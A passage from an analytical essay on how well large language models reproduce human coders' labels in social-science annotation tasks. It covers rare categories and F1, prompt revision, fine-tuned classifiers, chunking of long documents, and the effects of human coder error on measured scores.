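|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto sentence about the future | 61% | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Speech about immigration | 46% | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Anti-immigration speech | 17% | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Neutral speech about immigration | 12% | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
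| Mention of a political group | 6% | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Mention of a racial or ethnic group | 2.6% | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Mention of a religious group | 1.7% | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Gab posts, category "CV" | 0.4% | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The three immigration tasks and a fourth on pro-immigration speeches use the same set of speeches from the US Congress. Across the four, F1 ranged from 0.26 to 0.81, the widest gap within any dataset in the study. Accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.88, and the task with the lowest accuracy had the highest F1.

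GPT-4 labelled religious groups better than immigration speeches, although its F1 was 20 points lower for religion. It found about the same share of positives in both tasks, but wrongly flagged under 2% of the negatives for religion and about 27% for immigration. Mentions of religion are so rare that 17 false positives halved precision.

The neutral speeches differ because GPT-4 found only a quarter of them, so more positives would hardly have helped. Its F1 of 0.26 is barely above the 0.21 it would have got by flagging every speech as neutral.

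Pangakis and Wolken attribute weak results to tasks that are abstract or need cultural knowledge, such as telling national, racial and religious identities apart. For race and religion, the scores suggest that rarity is the cause instead. The last column assumes that recall and specificity would stay the same in a collection with more positives. This may not hold exactly, but the increase from 0.6 to 0.9 is large enough to allow for considerable error.

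Both papers print the lowest prevalence, in the last row, as 0.04%, which is less than one positive in 1,000 texts. But a recall of 0.25 needs at least four positives, and one find, three misses and 29 false alarms reproduce all four scores. The test set therefore had a prevalence of 0.4%, and the printed figure is probably a slip in converting 0.004 to a percentage. If the true share were 0.04%, a random sample of 1,000 would contain four or more positives less than once in a thousand draws. At 0.4%, the F1 of "always yes" on this task is 0.008, ten times what the printed prevalence implies. The classifier's F1 on this task is the lowest in the study, but it depends on only four positive texts, and the 95% interval for a recall of one in four runs from 0.05 to 0.70.

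### Revising the prompt and repeating the question

Pangakis and Wolken revised each prompt at most once. GPT-4 agreed with the coders on about 80% of the 250 tuning texts, so they had roughly 50 disagreements to read per task. The most common mistake was a false positive on a text loosely related to the concept. For example, GPT-4 at first labeled any speech that mentioned a foreign country as being about immigration, and the revised prompt ruled this out.

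Revising the LLM's instructions brought small gains in accuracy and F1 for most tasks, mainly through higher precision. Recall fell in more tasks than it rose, as expected when most edits tell the LLM what to exclude. Even the small gains may be overstated, because they were measured on the same 250 texts that had prompted the edits. Changing the temperature, which controls how random an LLM's answers are, made no clear difference in the seven tasks tested.

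Asking GPT-4 the same question several times was more useful. When it gave the same label every time, its accuracy was 19.4 points higher than when its answers varied, its recall 16.4 points higher and its specificity 21.4 points higher. A researcher could therefore send the texts with varying answers to human coders, but this would catch only some of the errors. If the 19.4-point gap applied to an average accuracy of 0.855, the 15% of texts with varying answers would contain about a third of the errors, and the rest would be in texts that GPT-4 labeled the same way every time.

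### Fine-tuned classifiers

Before LLMs, researchers usually trained a classifier on human labels. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4 with BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018 that researchers fine-tune (train further) on labelled examples of a task. When BERT was fine-tuned on 250 examples, GPT-4 beat it on 18 of the 27 tasks. Only 14 tasks had enough human labels to fine-tune BERT on 1,000 examples, and BERT beat GPT-4 on 10 of them.

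| Classifier | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| BERT, 250 human labels | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| BERT, 1,000 human labels | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| BERT, 1,000 GPT-4 labels | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

BERT trained on 250 labeled texts had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-4, but it missed 70% of the positives in the median task. For identifying mentions of race, 250 training texts would include only six or seven positives. BERT and two related models had an F1 of zero on that task, yet their accuracy was 0.97, compared with 0.96 for GPT-4.

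The last row shows that it is cheaper to have an LLM label only the training data for another classifier. Labelling all 6.2 million tweets from one of the original studies with GPT-4 would have cost about $8,990, while labelling 1,000 of them to train BERT would have cost less than $15. The trained classifier also learns GPT-4's errors, including its tendency to flag too many tweets. Human labels for the same 1,000 tweets would have cost about $187 and taken a research assistant 12.5 hours.

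Pangakis and Wolken also use BERT as a safeguard against mistakes in the human labels, since such mistakes would lower both classifiers' scores. I think this protection is only partial, because BERT was trained on labels from the same coders. If the coders consistently marked some texts in a way that the codebook doesn't mention, BERT can learn that habit and score higher for it, while GPT-4 has only the written instructions. Some of BERT's advantage could come from this, and someone who wants to reproduce those coders' decisions may want that advantage.

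### Model, size and prompt in 2026

In March 2026, McLaren and colleagues tested six open-weight LLMs on four political science tasks, varying one choice at a time and keeping the hardware, model compression and prompt template the same. The models coded speeches in EU finance ministers' meetings for approval of a proposal, sentences from the European Parliament for how close the effects of climate change seem, news reports for economic tone, and New Zealand parliamentary speeches for topic. The scores are macro-F1, the average of F1 over the possible answers, so they aren't comparable with GPT-4's F1 scores above.

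A different model came first on each task: Llama 3.1 on approval, Qwen 3 on climate, DeepSeek R1 on economic tone and GPT OSS on topic. The best and worst models' average scores across the tasks differed by more than 0.15. GPT OSS, with 20 billion parameters, tied for the best average, while Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, and Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion, came last.

Size was no better a guide to performance within a single family of models. Gemma 3 improved with size and then levelled off, but DeepSeek R1 was best at 8 billion parameters and much worse at the next sizes up. McLaren and colleagues found that the developers had built the 8-billion-parameter version on Llama and the adjacent sizes on Qwen 2.5, which isn't clear from the models' names.

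Adding labelled examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek R1's average by about 0.05 and lowered GPT OSS's by 0.04 and Qwen 3's by 0.03. The last two had been the strongest without examples. Telling the model to act as an expert, or to reason step by step, had an average effect near zero, with large swings in both directions:

| Change | Task | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add examples | Climate | DeepSeek R1 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
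| Act as an expert | Climate | Llama 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Reason step by step | Climate | Llama 3.1 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Reason step by step | Economic tone | DeepSeek R1 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

This fits with the small average gains Pangakis and Wolken found from revising prompts, but it also shows that an average is a poor guide to any one project. Some of the swings are probably due to chance, because McLaren and colleagues ran each condition once, with settings that make answers partly random. The climate task also has three nested questions. Of its 1,037 sentences, about 112 mention environmental impacts, about 45 of those reach the third question, and coders gave about 15 of the 45 the rarer answer. A few different answers to the third question would noticeably change the task's average.

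McLaren and colleagues advise researchers to compare models on their own human-labelled sample first, then try adding examples, and adjust the prompt's wording last. They did not test closed models, and they note that fine-tuned classifiers such as BERT still do better on many annotation tasks, including some of theirs.

### Do newer models narrow the spread?

The cleanest way to test whether the spread in scores across tasks has shrunk would be to run an old and a new model on the same tasks and compare their scores for each concept. Pangakis and Wolken came close when they repeated 14 tasks in November 2023, seven months after the first run. Average accuracy had risen by 0.007 and average F1 by 0.022, which is too little to tell whether the weakest tasks were improving more than the others. More recent studies use different texts and codebooks, so they can show that scores still vary widely,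 but not whether the variation has shrunk.

F1 can still vary widely between codes. In *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026), Llama 3.3-70B assigned eleven expert codes to scientific articles, with F1 scores from about 0.05 to 0.85, the highest for "New Finding", a frequent code. Adding retrieved examples to the prompt raised F1 to 0.33 and 0.15 for the two weakest codes and left it at 0.86 for "New Finding", but lowered it from 0.20 to 0.15 for "Controversial".

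In *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026), three LLMs scored between 0.58 and 0.70 on disagreement with suggestions, and between 0.21 and 0.30 on sharing negative feedback. The negative feedback category had four positive examples, and according to the study, one misclassification could move scores on such small categories by 0.10 to 0.33.

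*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (Aryal, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten privacy policies that experts had labelled. The best F1 was 0.845 for statements about sharing data with third parties and 0.727 for statements about the company's own data collection. Adding definitions to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's overall F1 from 0.702 to 0.740 and lowered Gemini's from 0.794 to 0.775. The paper compares these scores with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 between the human labellers. The comparison favours the LLMs, because kappa is never higher than F1 for the same set of labels.

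*Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) has the largest codebook here, with 72 codes for messages about teaching. It measures overlap, the number of messages that both the LLM and the coder gave a code, divided by the number that either did. An overlap of x corresponds to an F1 of 2x / (1 + x). Averaged over the models, overlap was 0.63 for "Grading" (an F1 of about 0.77) and 0.03 for "Professional Development Needs" (about 0.06). Only eight codes had an overlap above 0.4, and about 35 were below 0.2. Rarity can't explain all the low scores, since some of the worst codes were common. The LLMs tended to do better on codes with concrete wording they could recognise, and worst on codes that required guessing at the writer's intent.

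The same study does show that newer models no longer undercoded. GPT-4o left 40.7% of messages without any code, compared with 2.2% for the human coders, and had a precision of 50.1% and a recall of 27.0%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus applied about as many codes as people did, and their precision and recall were within five points of each other. This is little evidence, however, of whether they agree with people on the hardest codes.

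A simple calculation gives another reason to doubt that better models will close the gap between common and rare concepts. The typical GPT-4 task has a recall of 0.83 and a false positive rate of 14.5%. Suppose a newer model halves both the misses and the false alarms. F1 then rises from 0.73 to 0.86 at 24.5% prevalence and from 0.10 to 0.20 at 1%, so the gap grows slightly. To narrow it, a newer model would have to improve most on the rare concepts, and its specificity would have to get very close to 1.

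High overall agreement can hide poor performance on rare categories. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026), top models agreed with adjudicated human labels 87% to 93% of the time, an even narrower range than the middle half of GPT-4's accuracy scores. In *Evaluation of the Automated Labeling Method for Taxonomic Nomenclature*, Inoshita, Sugeno and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to sort the names of some 48,000 spider species by origin, such as body shape, place or person. Across the six categories, accuracy ranged from 89% to 95%, but F1 ranged from 27% to 90%. For names from modern or past culture, accuracy was 94.7% and F1 was 32.2%. Only about 3% of names belong to that category, so answering no for every name would have been 97% accurate. Inoshita and colleagues had chosen among their prompts by accuracy, which ranged only from 89.3% to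 93.2% on average.

### Memorised labels and mistaken coders

A replication measures how well an LLM reproduces one group of coders' labels from one published study. Studies in leading journals may tend to use concepts that coders could apply consistently, so an LLM could match human labels less well in a new project with a rough codebook. Pangakis and Wolken found no difference in performance between tasks where they had the exact instructions and tasks where they had to paraphrase them, but with 27 tasks they could have detected only a large difference.

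Some of the agreement could also come from labels that the LLM memorised during training, a problem called contamination. Pangakis and Wolken chose non-public datasets to avoid it, and suggest that this may be why their scores were lower than in earlier work on public benchmarks. The texts themselves may still have been in the training data, but without the labels.

GPT-4 may have seen the labels for one dataset. The preprint notes that the Gab posts came from the Gab Hate Corpus, which other researchers had introduced separately. If GPT-4 did see those labels, they helped it little, since its F1 on the two Gab tasks was 0.06 and 0.35.

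Other replications have weaker protection against the model having seen the data in training. Three of McLaren and colleagues' four tasks use labels from the original studies' published materials, and the privacy policies in Aryal and colleagues' test come from a widely used dataset. Inoshita and colleagues accept that GPT-4o-mini may have seen part of the spider data, but argue that this doesn't matter because they were testing what it understands about species names. Their result still doesn't show a biologist how well the model would label names that nobody has classified yet.

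The scores also count every disagreement as the LLM's mistake. Coders' errors therefore usually make the LLM look worse than it is, and the effect can be large when the concept is rare. If ten of the 29 false alarms in the "CV" task were real cases that the coders had overlooked, GPT-4's precision would be 0.37 instead of 0.03. Pangakis and Wolken compared GPT-4's scores with the reliability figures that the original studies had reported for 21 of the tasks. GPT-4 did badly where human coders had agreed poorly with one another, but above that level, better agreement hardly predicted better scores.

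Tai and Li gave Llama and Gemma the same codebook and documents, and the two models made many of their errors on the same documents. Tai and Li read this as a sign of a shared source, which could be an unclear codebook entry, a hard document or a wrong reference label. The two models may also have learned the same misconception from similar training text. Only a person who rereads those documents without seeing either label can tell which explanation is right.

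## Long documents

Most texts in these replications were short: tweets, headlines, survey answers and single sentences from manifestos. Court judgments, interview transcripts and anthropologists' field reports can be thousands of words long, and one sentence may determine whether such a document expresses a concept.

In a long document, an LLM may overlook a concept that occupies a single passage, which lowers recall. Long documents also mention many subjects in passing, and each mention is another chance for a false positive, which lowers specificity. Any given concept tends to be less rare among long documents because they have more room for it, and this higher prevalence raises precision and F1 even if recall and specificity stay the same.

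Two studies of related tasks found that LLMs miss more in longer documents. In *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026), LLMs were less likely to find the sentences about a given aspect of a document when the document was longer, and when the sentences came late in the text. In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o detected a smaller share of the inconsistencies in design documents as the documents grew, with a sharp drop beyond 5,000 characters. Finding an inconsistency means comparing two places in a text, which is harder than recognising a concept in one place, so the drop for ordinary labelling may be smaller.

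### Classifying passage by passage

A common remedy is to split the document into passages, have the LLM label each one, and count the document as positive if the LLM flags any passage. Suppose a document has 20 passages, and the LLM flags a relevant passage 80% of the time and wrongly flags an irrelevant one 2% of the time.

An irrelevant document stays unflagged only if the LLM gets all 20 passages right. The probability of that is 0.98^20 = 0.67, so the method flags 33% of irrelevant documents. A document with one relevant passage escapes only if the LLM misses that passage (probability 0.20) and flags none of the other 19 (0.98^19 = 0.68). The method therefore misses 14% of these documents and catches 86%. For a document with k passages, m of them relevant, a passage recall of r and a passage false alarm rate of f, the formulas are:

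False positive rate = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Recall = 1 − (1 − r)^m × (1 − f)^(k − m)

In 1,000 documents at 10% prevalence, the method finds 86 of the 100 relevant documents and wrongly flags 299 of the other 900. Precision is 0.22 and F1 is 0.36. Accuracy is 0.69, well below the 0.90 that an LLM would get by always answering no. Yet the LLM labels 98% of individual passages correctly. Only 100 of the 20,000 passages contain the concept, so splitting the documents makes it 20 times rarer, which lowers precision.

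In about 6 of the 86 documents the LLM correctly flagged, it missed the relevant passage and flagged another one. The document still gets the right label, but a researcher who opened the flagged passage wouldn't find the concept there. The share of these accidental matches grows with document length, which is why recall rises in the table below while every other measure gets worse.

| Passages per document | Recall | Irrelevant documents flagged | Precision at 10% prevalence | F1 |
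|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 10% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 64% | 0.14 | 0.24 |

A prompt for passages therefore needs a much stricter standard than a prompt for whole documents. To flag only 2% of irrelevant documents with 20 passages each, the LLM must wrongly flag no more than one passage in 1,000.

The calculation assumes that errors on different passages are independent. In practice, false alarms probably cluster, because a document on a related subject contains many passages that nearly match the concept. A 2% false alarm rate per passage means an average of 0.4 false alarms per irrelevant document. The method would flag 2% of irrelevant documents if these false alarms were concentrated in as few documents as possible, and 40% if no document had more than one. The 33% calculated under independence is near the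 top of this range, so it is a pessimistic estimate for many collections.

### Other ways to combine passages

One alternative is to require at least two flagged passages. Another is to keep the any-passage rule but use a stricter cut-off for each passage. The table compares them for documents of 20 passages at 10% prevalence. The figures for the stricter cut-off are based on an assumed passage recall of 0.65 and an assumed passage false alarm rate of 0.2%.

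| Rule | Irrelevant documents flagged | Recall, one relevant passage | Precision, one relevant passage | Recall, three relevant passages | Precision, three relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any passage | 33% | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| At least two passages | 6% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Any passage, stricter cut-off | 4% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.73 |

Requiring two positive passages works well when a concept recurs through a document and badly when it appears only once. The stricter cut-off does better in both cases here, but it can be used only if the LLM gives graded answers that separate clear passages from doubtful ones.

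Averaging the passage labels works poorly for a concept that appears only once in a document. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, one relevant passage in 20 gives an average of 0.05, far below any ordinary cut-off. Averaging is better suited to identifying a document's main topic.

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, tested averaging LLM answers across chunks of a document. They used 15 collections of biomedical abstracts that experts had screened for reviews of drug research. Four open-weight LLMs judged whether each abstract belonged in the review, either from the whole abstract or from chunks of up to 800 characters. Splitting reduced the average precision-recall area from 0.363 to 0.246 but raised MCC slightly, from 0.171 to 0.179. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the whole-abstract method used the probabilities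 that the LLM assigned to "yes" and "no", while the chunk method used only a yes or no for each chunk. An abstract split into three chunks can have only four different averages, so the ranking is coarse. Asking for a plain yes or no on the whole abstract gave an area of 0.228, so splitting did about as well as whole abstracts when neither method used probabilities. The abstracts averaged only 180 to 270 words, so the experiment is weak evidence about long documents.

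People can also read the flagged passages and discard the false alarms. In the 1,000 documents above, the LLM flags 80 relevant passages and 398 irrelevant ones. Reading these 478 passages, about 2% of the text, would raise precision to 1 and leave recall at 0.80, for an F1 of 0.89. This works if a reader can judge each passage without the rest of the document.

With enough labelled documents, a researcher can train a model to combine the passages. *Classifying long legal documents using short random chunks* (Cabrera-Diego, 2025) sorted about 12,400 legal documents into 18 types, such as treaties, contracts and witness statements. A small language model processed randomly chosen chunks of at most 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a second network combined the results. The median F1, weighted by class size, was 0.87 with 20 chunks, 0.89 with 48 and 0.90 with 62. Random chunks are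 enough for this task because nearly every page of a treaty looks like part of a treaty. They would fail for a concept that appears in one paragraph, because a quarter of the documents had 160 paragraphs or more, and 48 random chunks would include a particular one of those paragraphs at most 30% of the time.

### What splitting costs

Splitting a document can cut a relevant passage in two. *LLMs for LLMs* (2025), which deals with long legal documents, adds a chunk at each boundary, made of the end of one chunk and the beginning of the next. This turns 20 chunks into 39. If errors on the extra chunks were independent of the other errors, the share of irrelevant documents flagged would rise from 33% to 55%. The actual increase would be smaller, because the extra chunks repeat text from the original ones and the LLM is likely to make the same mistakes on it.

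Splitting a document can also remove context that a passage depends on. "They should be sent home" expresses an attitude towards refugees only if "they" are refugees. Flanders, Nungsari and Cheong (2025), in *AI Coding with Few-Shot Prompting for Thematic Analysis*, split 2,530 Malaysian news articles at line breaks. They gave GPT-3.5 a one-paragraph summary of the article with each passage to restore the missing context. GPT-3.5 sometimes described the content of the summary instead of the passage, so they shortened the summaries and rewrote the prompt to separate the two.

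Some concepts need evidence from several parts of a document. In *ChunkRank* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 answered questions about documents that fitted easily into one prompt. Splitting the documents did not improve accuracy, and reading the whole document worked better on questions that required combining facts from different parts. The task was question answering, but applying a codebook entry such as "the speaker contradicts an earlier promise" also requires this.

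Splitting documents into chunks also affects the balance between precision and recall. *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) had a small Llama model propose codes for 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Human coders had identified 41 initial codes. Depending on the settings, the model produced as few as 98 codes from whole interviews and as many as 16,000 from chunks. The codes from whole interviews covered fewer of the human codes, but a larger share of the model's codes were relevant. Splitting therefore raised recall and lowered precision, as in the arithmetic above.

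### Descriptions of rituals

The most detailed evidence on long texts comes from anthropology. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLMs on 567 excerpts describing rituals in 73 cultures. The excerpts were 43 to 8,924 words long, with a median of 653. The codebook had 121 features. The first 115 covered matters such as the ritual's function, dancing, purification and painful ordeals; 100 were yes-or-no and 15 had several possible answers. One expert had coded nearly all of the 115, and pairs of coders had labelled the last six, which concerned people moving or making sounds in unison.

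Each LLM received the excerpt and a definition of one feature, or of all the features in a category at once. Four models also answered the category prompt ten times, with the most common answer used as the final one. Perplexity Sonar, which can search the web, received only the ritual's name and the source details. Across all models and prompts, the mean F1 on the 115 features ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. The table gives each model's best result.

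| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The low scores come mostly from false alarms. Even the strongest models were wrong about roughly two of every three features they marked as present. Asking about a whole category at once helped a little, mainly because the models then marked fewer features as present. Claude's precision rose from 0.25 to 0.33 and its recall fell from 0.76 to 0.66. Features that are explicit in a text, such as dancing or a funeral, reached an F1 above 0.60 with the best models. Features that need interpretation, such as psychological discomfort, stayed below 0.30.

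Goodall and colleagues compared the LLMs with a baseline that always gives a feature's most common answer. Most features are absent from most rituals, so this baseline nearly always answers no and has a mean F1 of 0.02. Choosing the best model for each feature gives a mean of 0.47. Always answering yes is a harder baseline to beat. Features were present in 15.6% of cases, and if that share holds for the yes-or-no features, always answering yes would give a mean F1 of at most 0.27. The four strongest models score well above that, but Qwen, Perplexity and Llama don't.

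### Length and the two kinds of error

Goodall and colleagues then fitted regression models to more than 1.1 million individual labels, separating the 15.6% of cases where the feature was present from the 84.4% where it was absent. Judging by the range of lengths, one standard deviation of log length is a bit more than a doubling of length. When the feature was absent, each standard deviation increase reduced the odds of a correct "no" by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, 95% interval 0.56 to 0.60). When it was present, the same increase raised the odds of a correct "yes" by 8% (odds ratio 1.08, 95% interval 1.05 to 1.12), perhaps because a fuller description gives more cues.

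Suppose an LLM correctly rejects an absent feature 80% of the time in a text of average length, which is odds of 4 to 1. In a text one standard deviation longer, the odds would fall to 2.3 to 1, or 70% of the time, so the false alarm rate would rise from 20% to 30%. A detection rate of 70% would rise to only 72%. If 15.6% of features were present, precision would fall from 0.39 to 0.31 and F1 from 0.50 to 0.43.

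The measured effect on F1 was much smaller. In the analysis with one F1 score per ritual, an increase of one standard deviation in log length lowered F1 by 0.015 in the main text and by 0.019 in the supplement. Adding length and other text properties to the regression explained only two or three percentage points more of the variation. The effect on F1 is probably small because longer accounts have room for more features, which raises prevalence. If prevalence rose from 15.6% to about 20%, F1 in the example would fall by only 0.02. A researcher who looked only at F1 would conclude that length hardly matters, even though the false alarm rate had risen by half.

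The human labels could also explain part of the effect. In the six-feature data, individual coders raised few false alarms (4% on average) but missed about half of the positives. The single expert who coded the other features may also have missed some, and missed more of them in long texts. If so, some of the extra LLM labels counted as false alarms were correct.

For those six features, the F1 of one coder against the other measures how well the two agree on positives and gives a standard for the LLMs. The table shows it next to the best F1 that any of the 18 combinations of model and prompt reached.

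| Feature (in unison) | F1 between the two coders | Best LLM F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Singing | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dancing | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Praying | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Chanting | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Other movement | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Marching | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The best LLM result for each feature was below the coders on the features where they agreed most, and level with them or slightly ahead where they agreed least. Because each of these results is the best of 18, the comparison overstates the LLMs' performance. The best single combination, GPT-OSS with the category prompt, averaged 0.545 over the six features. When asked about one feature at a time, Llama answered yes to nearly everything (recall 0.99, precision 0.21) and averaged 0.33. DeepSeek and Perplexity did no better than Llama's average on this set, although both easily beat the most-common-answer baseline.

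### Studies that found little or no effect

Pangakis and Wolken found no correlation between GPT-4's performance on their 27 tasks and how long the texts were or how hard they were to read. But their texts were short, apart from some congressional speeches and Cold War documents, and differences between the 27 concepts could have hidden a modest effect of length.

Flanders and colleagues looked for an effect of text length within a single project. GPT-3.5 wrote a short theme for each news passage or marked it irrelevant, and three reviewers judged the results. The final version had an F1 of 0.82, with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.97. Reviewers approved the coding about equally often for short and long passages, and for short and long articles. But the passages were single paragraphs, so even the long ones were short, and the coding prompts left out the full article. In the first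 round, very short passages were coded worst, so the team raised the minimum length from 50 to 100 characters.

Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Limits*, used laws, parliamentary speeches and media reports of at least 512 tokens, each labeled with one of 21 policy topics. They trained three copies of Longformer, a model built for long inputs, on texts cut off after 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. The cut-off length made no significant difference, probably because the opening of a bill usually reveals its topic. But if a concept appears once at an unpredictable place in a 2,000-token document, cutting the text off after 512 tokens would miss it about three quarters of the time.

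Sebők and colleagues also compared LLMs with classifiers they had trained on about 150,000 labelled texts. The scores are F1 averaged over topics, weighted by the number of documents in each.

| Model | English | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no examples | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 0.64 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.64 | not tested |
| Three trained classifiers | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.81 |

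The test had no short texts for comparison, so it can't show whether length caused GPT-4 Turbo's weaker results. The trained classifiers also had the advantage of learning the coders' habits from a very large number of examples. For those classifiers, the length of the training texts mattered. One trained only on short texts had an F1 of 0.69 on long texts, compared with 0.75 for one trained on long texts and 0.76 for one trained on a mixture.

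The errors in that study illustrate how long texts can lead to false labels. One trained classifier put 14.6% of documents about civil rights under government operations, and 10.5% of those about labour under macroeconomics. A debate on unemployment can cover both labour and the economy, but the codebook allows only one topic per document. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each topic would avoid forcing that choice, but the researcher would have to decide how much discussion counts as a yes.

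Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested long prompts made up of many short documents. They had eight LLMs label 3,962 tweets on four variables, with 1 to 1,000 tweets in each prompt. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight models lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, while costs fell by more than 80%. With 250 or more, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini lost 27 to 36 points, partly because their answers no longer followed the required format.

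A second experiment varied the number of variables, with 25 tweets in each prompt. Going from one variable to 25 lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 6.1 points for seven of the models and by 15.5 points for GPT-5-nano. To test whether length or the number of questions was responsible, the experiment included a four-variable prompt padded with background text to the length of the 25-variable prompt. The models did as well on it as on the ordinary four-variable prompt, so the loss came from the extra questions rather than the length.

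This experiment shows that LLMs can ignore text identified as background. The rest of a long document is different, because any paragraph could be evidence for a yes. Pipal and colleagues also measured accuracy. The rarest class on one variable had only 35 tweets, so an LLM could have missed all of them and lost less than five points of accuracy on that variable.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from the range of document lengths they cover. A study of tweets or single paragraphs can't detect an effect that builds up over thousands of words. The longest excerpt in the ritual data was about 200 times as long as the shortest.

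The effect of document length also depends on the type of concept. A topic runs through a whole document, so extra text repeats the evidence and cutting it off does little harm. A feature of a ritual may appear in only one sentence, and any other sentence could trigger a false positive. Other concepts depend on how several parts of a text relate to each other. *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026) found that correctly coded transcripts were shorter on average than incorrectly coded ones under all eight combinations of settings it compared, by 41 to 92 tokens. The pattern reversed for one theme, which concerned how two quantities vary together, when the LLM was instructed to reason step by step. Shortening the transcripts would probably have helped with most of the themes but hurt that one.

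The choice of score also matters, because accuracy and F1 combine false positives and false negatives, and document length can raise one while lowering the other. Among these studies, only Goodall and colleagues estimated the effect of length separately for present and absent features.

The effect of the model's age and size is harder to assess. Flanders and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and Pangakis and Wolken used GPT-4, yet neither study found an effect of document length, so old models alone can't explain why other studies did. Goodall and colleagues tested newer models and found large differences in how often they raised false alarms, but their regression estimates a single effect of length for all models together, so it doesn't show whether length affected the strongest models less. None of the studies tested the most capable models of late 2026.

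A researcher can check whether document length affects accuracy in a particular collection by splitting the validation sample at the median length and calculating recall and specificity for each half. The recall estimates will be less certain because each half has fewer positives. At a recall of 0.80, 245 positives give a margin of error of 5 points, which widens to about 7 points for each half if the positives divide evenly.

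## When human coders disagree with one another

Nearly all the scores so far, including those split by document length, treat every human label as correct. But coders overlook passages, get tired and read the same rule in different ways. A small rate of human error does little harm to the scores when a concept is common, but it can cut the measured F1 of a flawless LLM by more than half when the concept is rare.

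### A perfect LLM and an imperfect coder

Suppose 5% of 10,000 documents express a concept and an LLM labels every document correctly. A human coder with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 labels the same documents. The coder marks yes on 450 of the 500 documents that express the concept and on 190 of the 9,500 that don't, for 640 yes labels. When the LLM is scored against the coder's labels, the coder's 190 wrong yes labels count as misses by the LLM, and the 50 cases the coder overlooked count as false alarms. The LLM therefore appears to have a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.70, an F1 of 0.79 and an accuracy of 0.98.

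If an LLM labels every text correctly but is scored against a human coder who makes mistakes, its apparent precision equals the coder's recall. Its apparent recall equals the coder's precision, which falls as the concept gets rarer if the coder's error rates stay the same.

| True prevalence | Coder's yes labels | Apparent precision | Apparent recall | Apparent F1 | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
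| 50% | 4,600 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 1,960 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| 5% | 640 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 288 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.98 |

At 1% prevalence, 198 of the coder's 288 yes labels are wrong. These errors cause most of the drop in the LLM's apparent F1, so carefully rereading the texts the coder labeled yes quickly improves the measurement. If the coder's specificity rose to 0.998, the LLM's apparent F1 would be 0.86.

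The calculation assumes that the coder's mistakes are independent of the LLM's. If both mislabel the same documents, the scores are too high instead of too low. At 5% prevalence, an LLM that made exactly the same mistakes as the coder would have an F1 of 1 against the coder's labels but would be wrong about 240 documents.

### What raw agreement hides

If a second person with the same error rates labels the same documents independently, the two coders agree on 95.4% of documents at 5% prevalence. Each marks 640 documents yes, but only 409 documents get a yes from both, so the F1 between them is 0.64. At 1% prevalence they agree on 95.9% of documents and their F1 is 0.30. Nearly all the agreement is on documents that both marked no.

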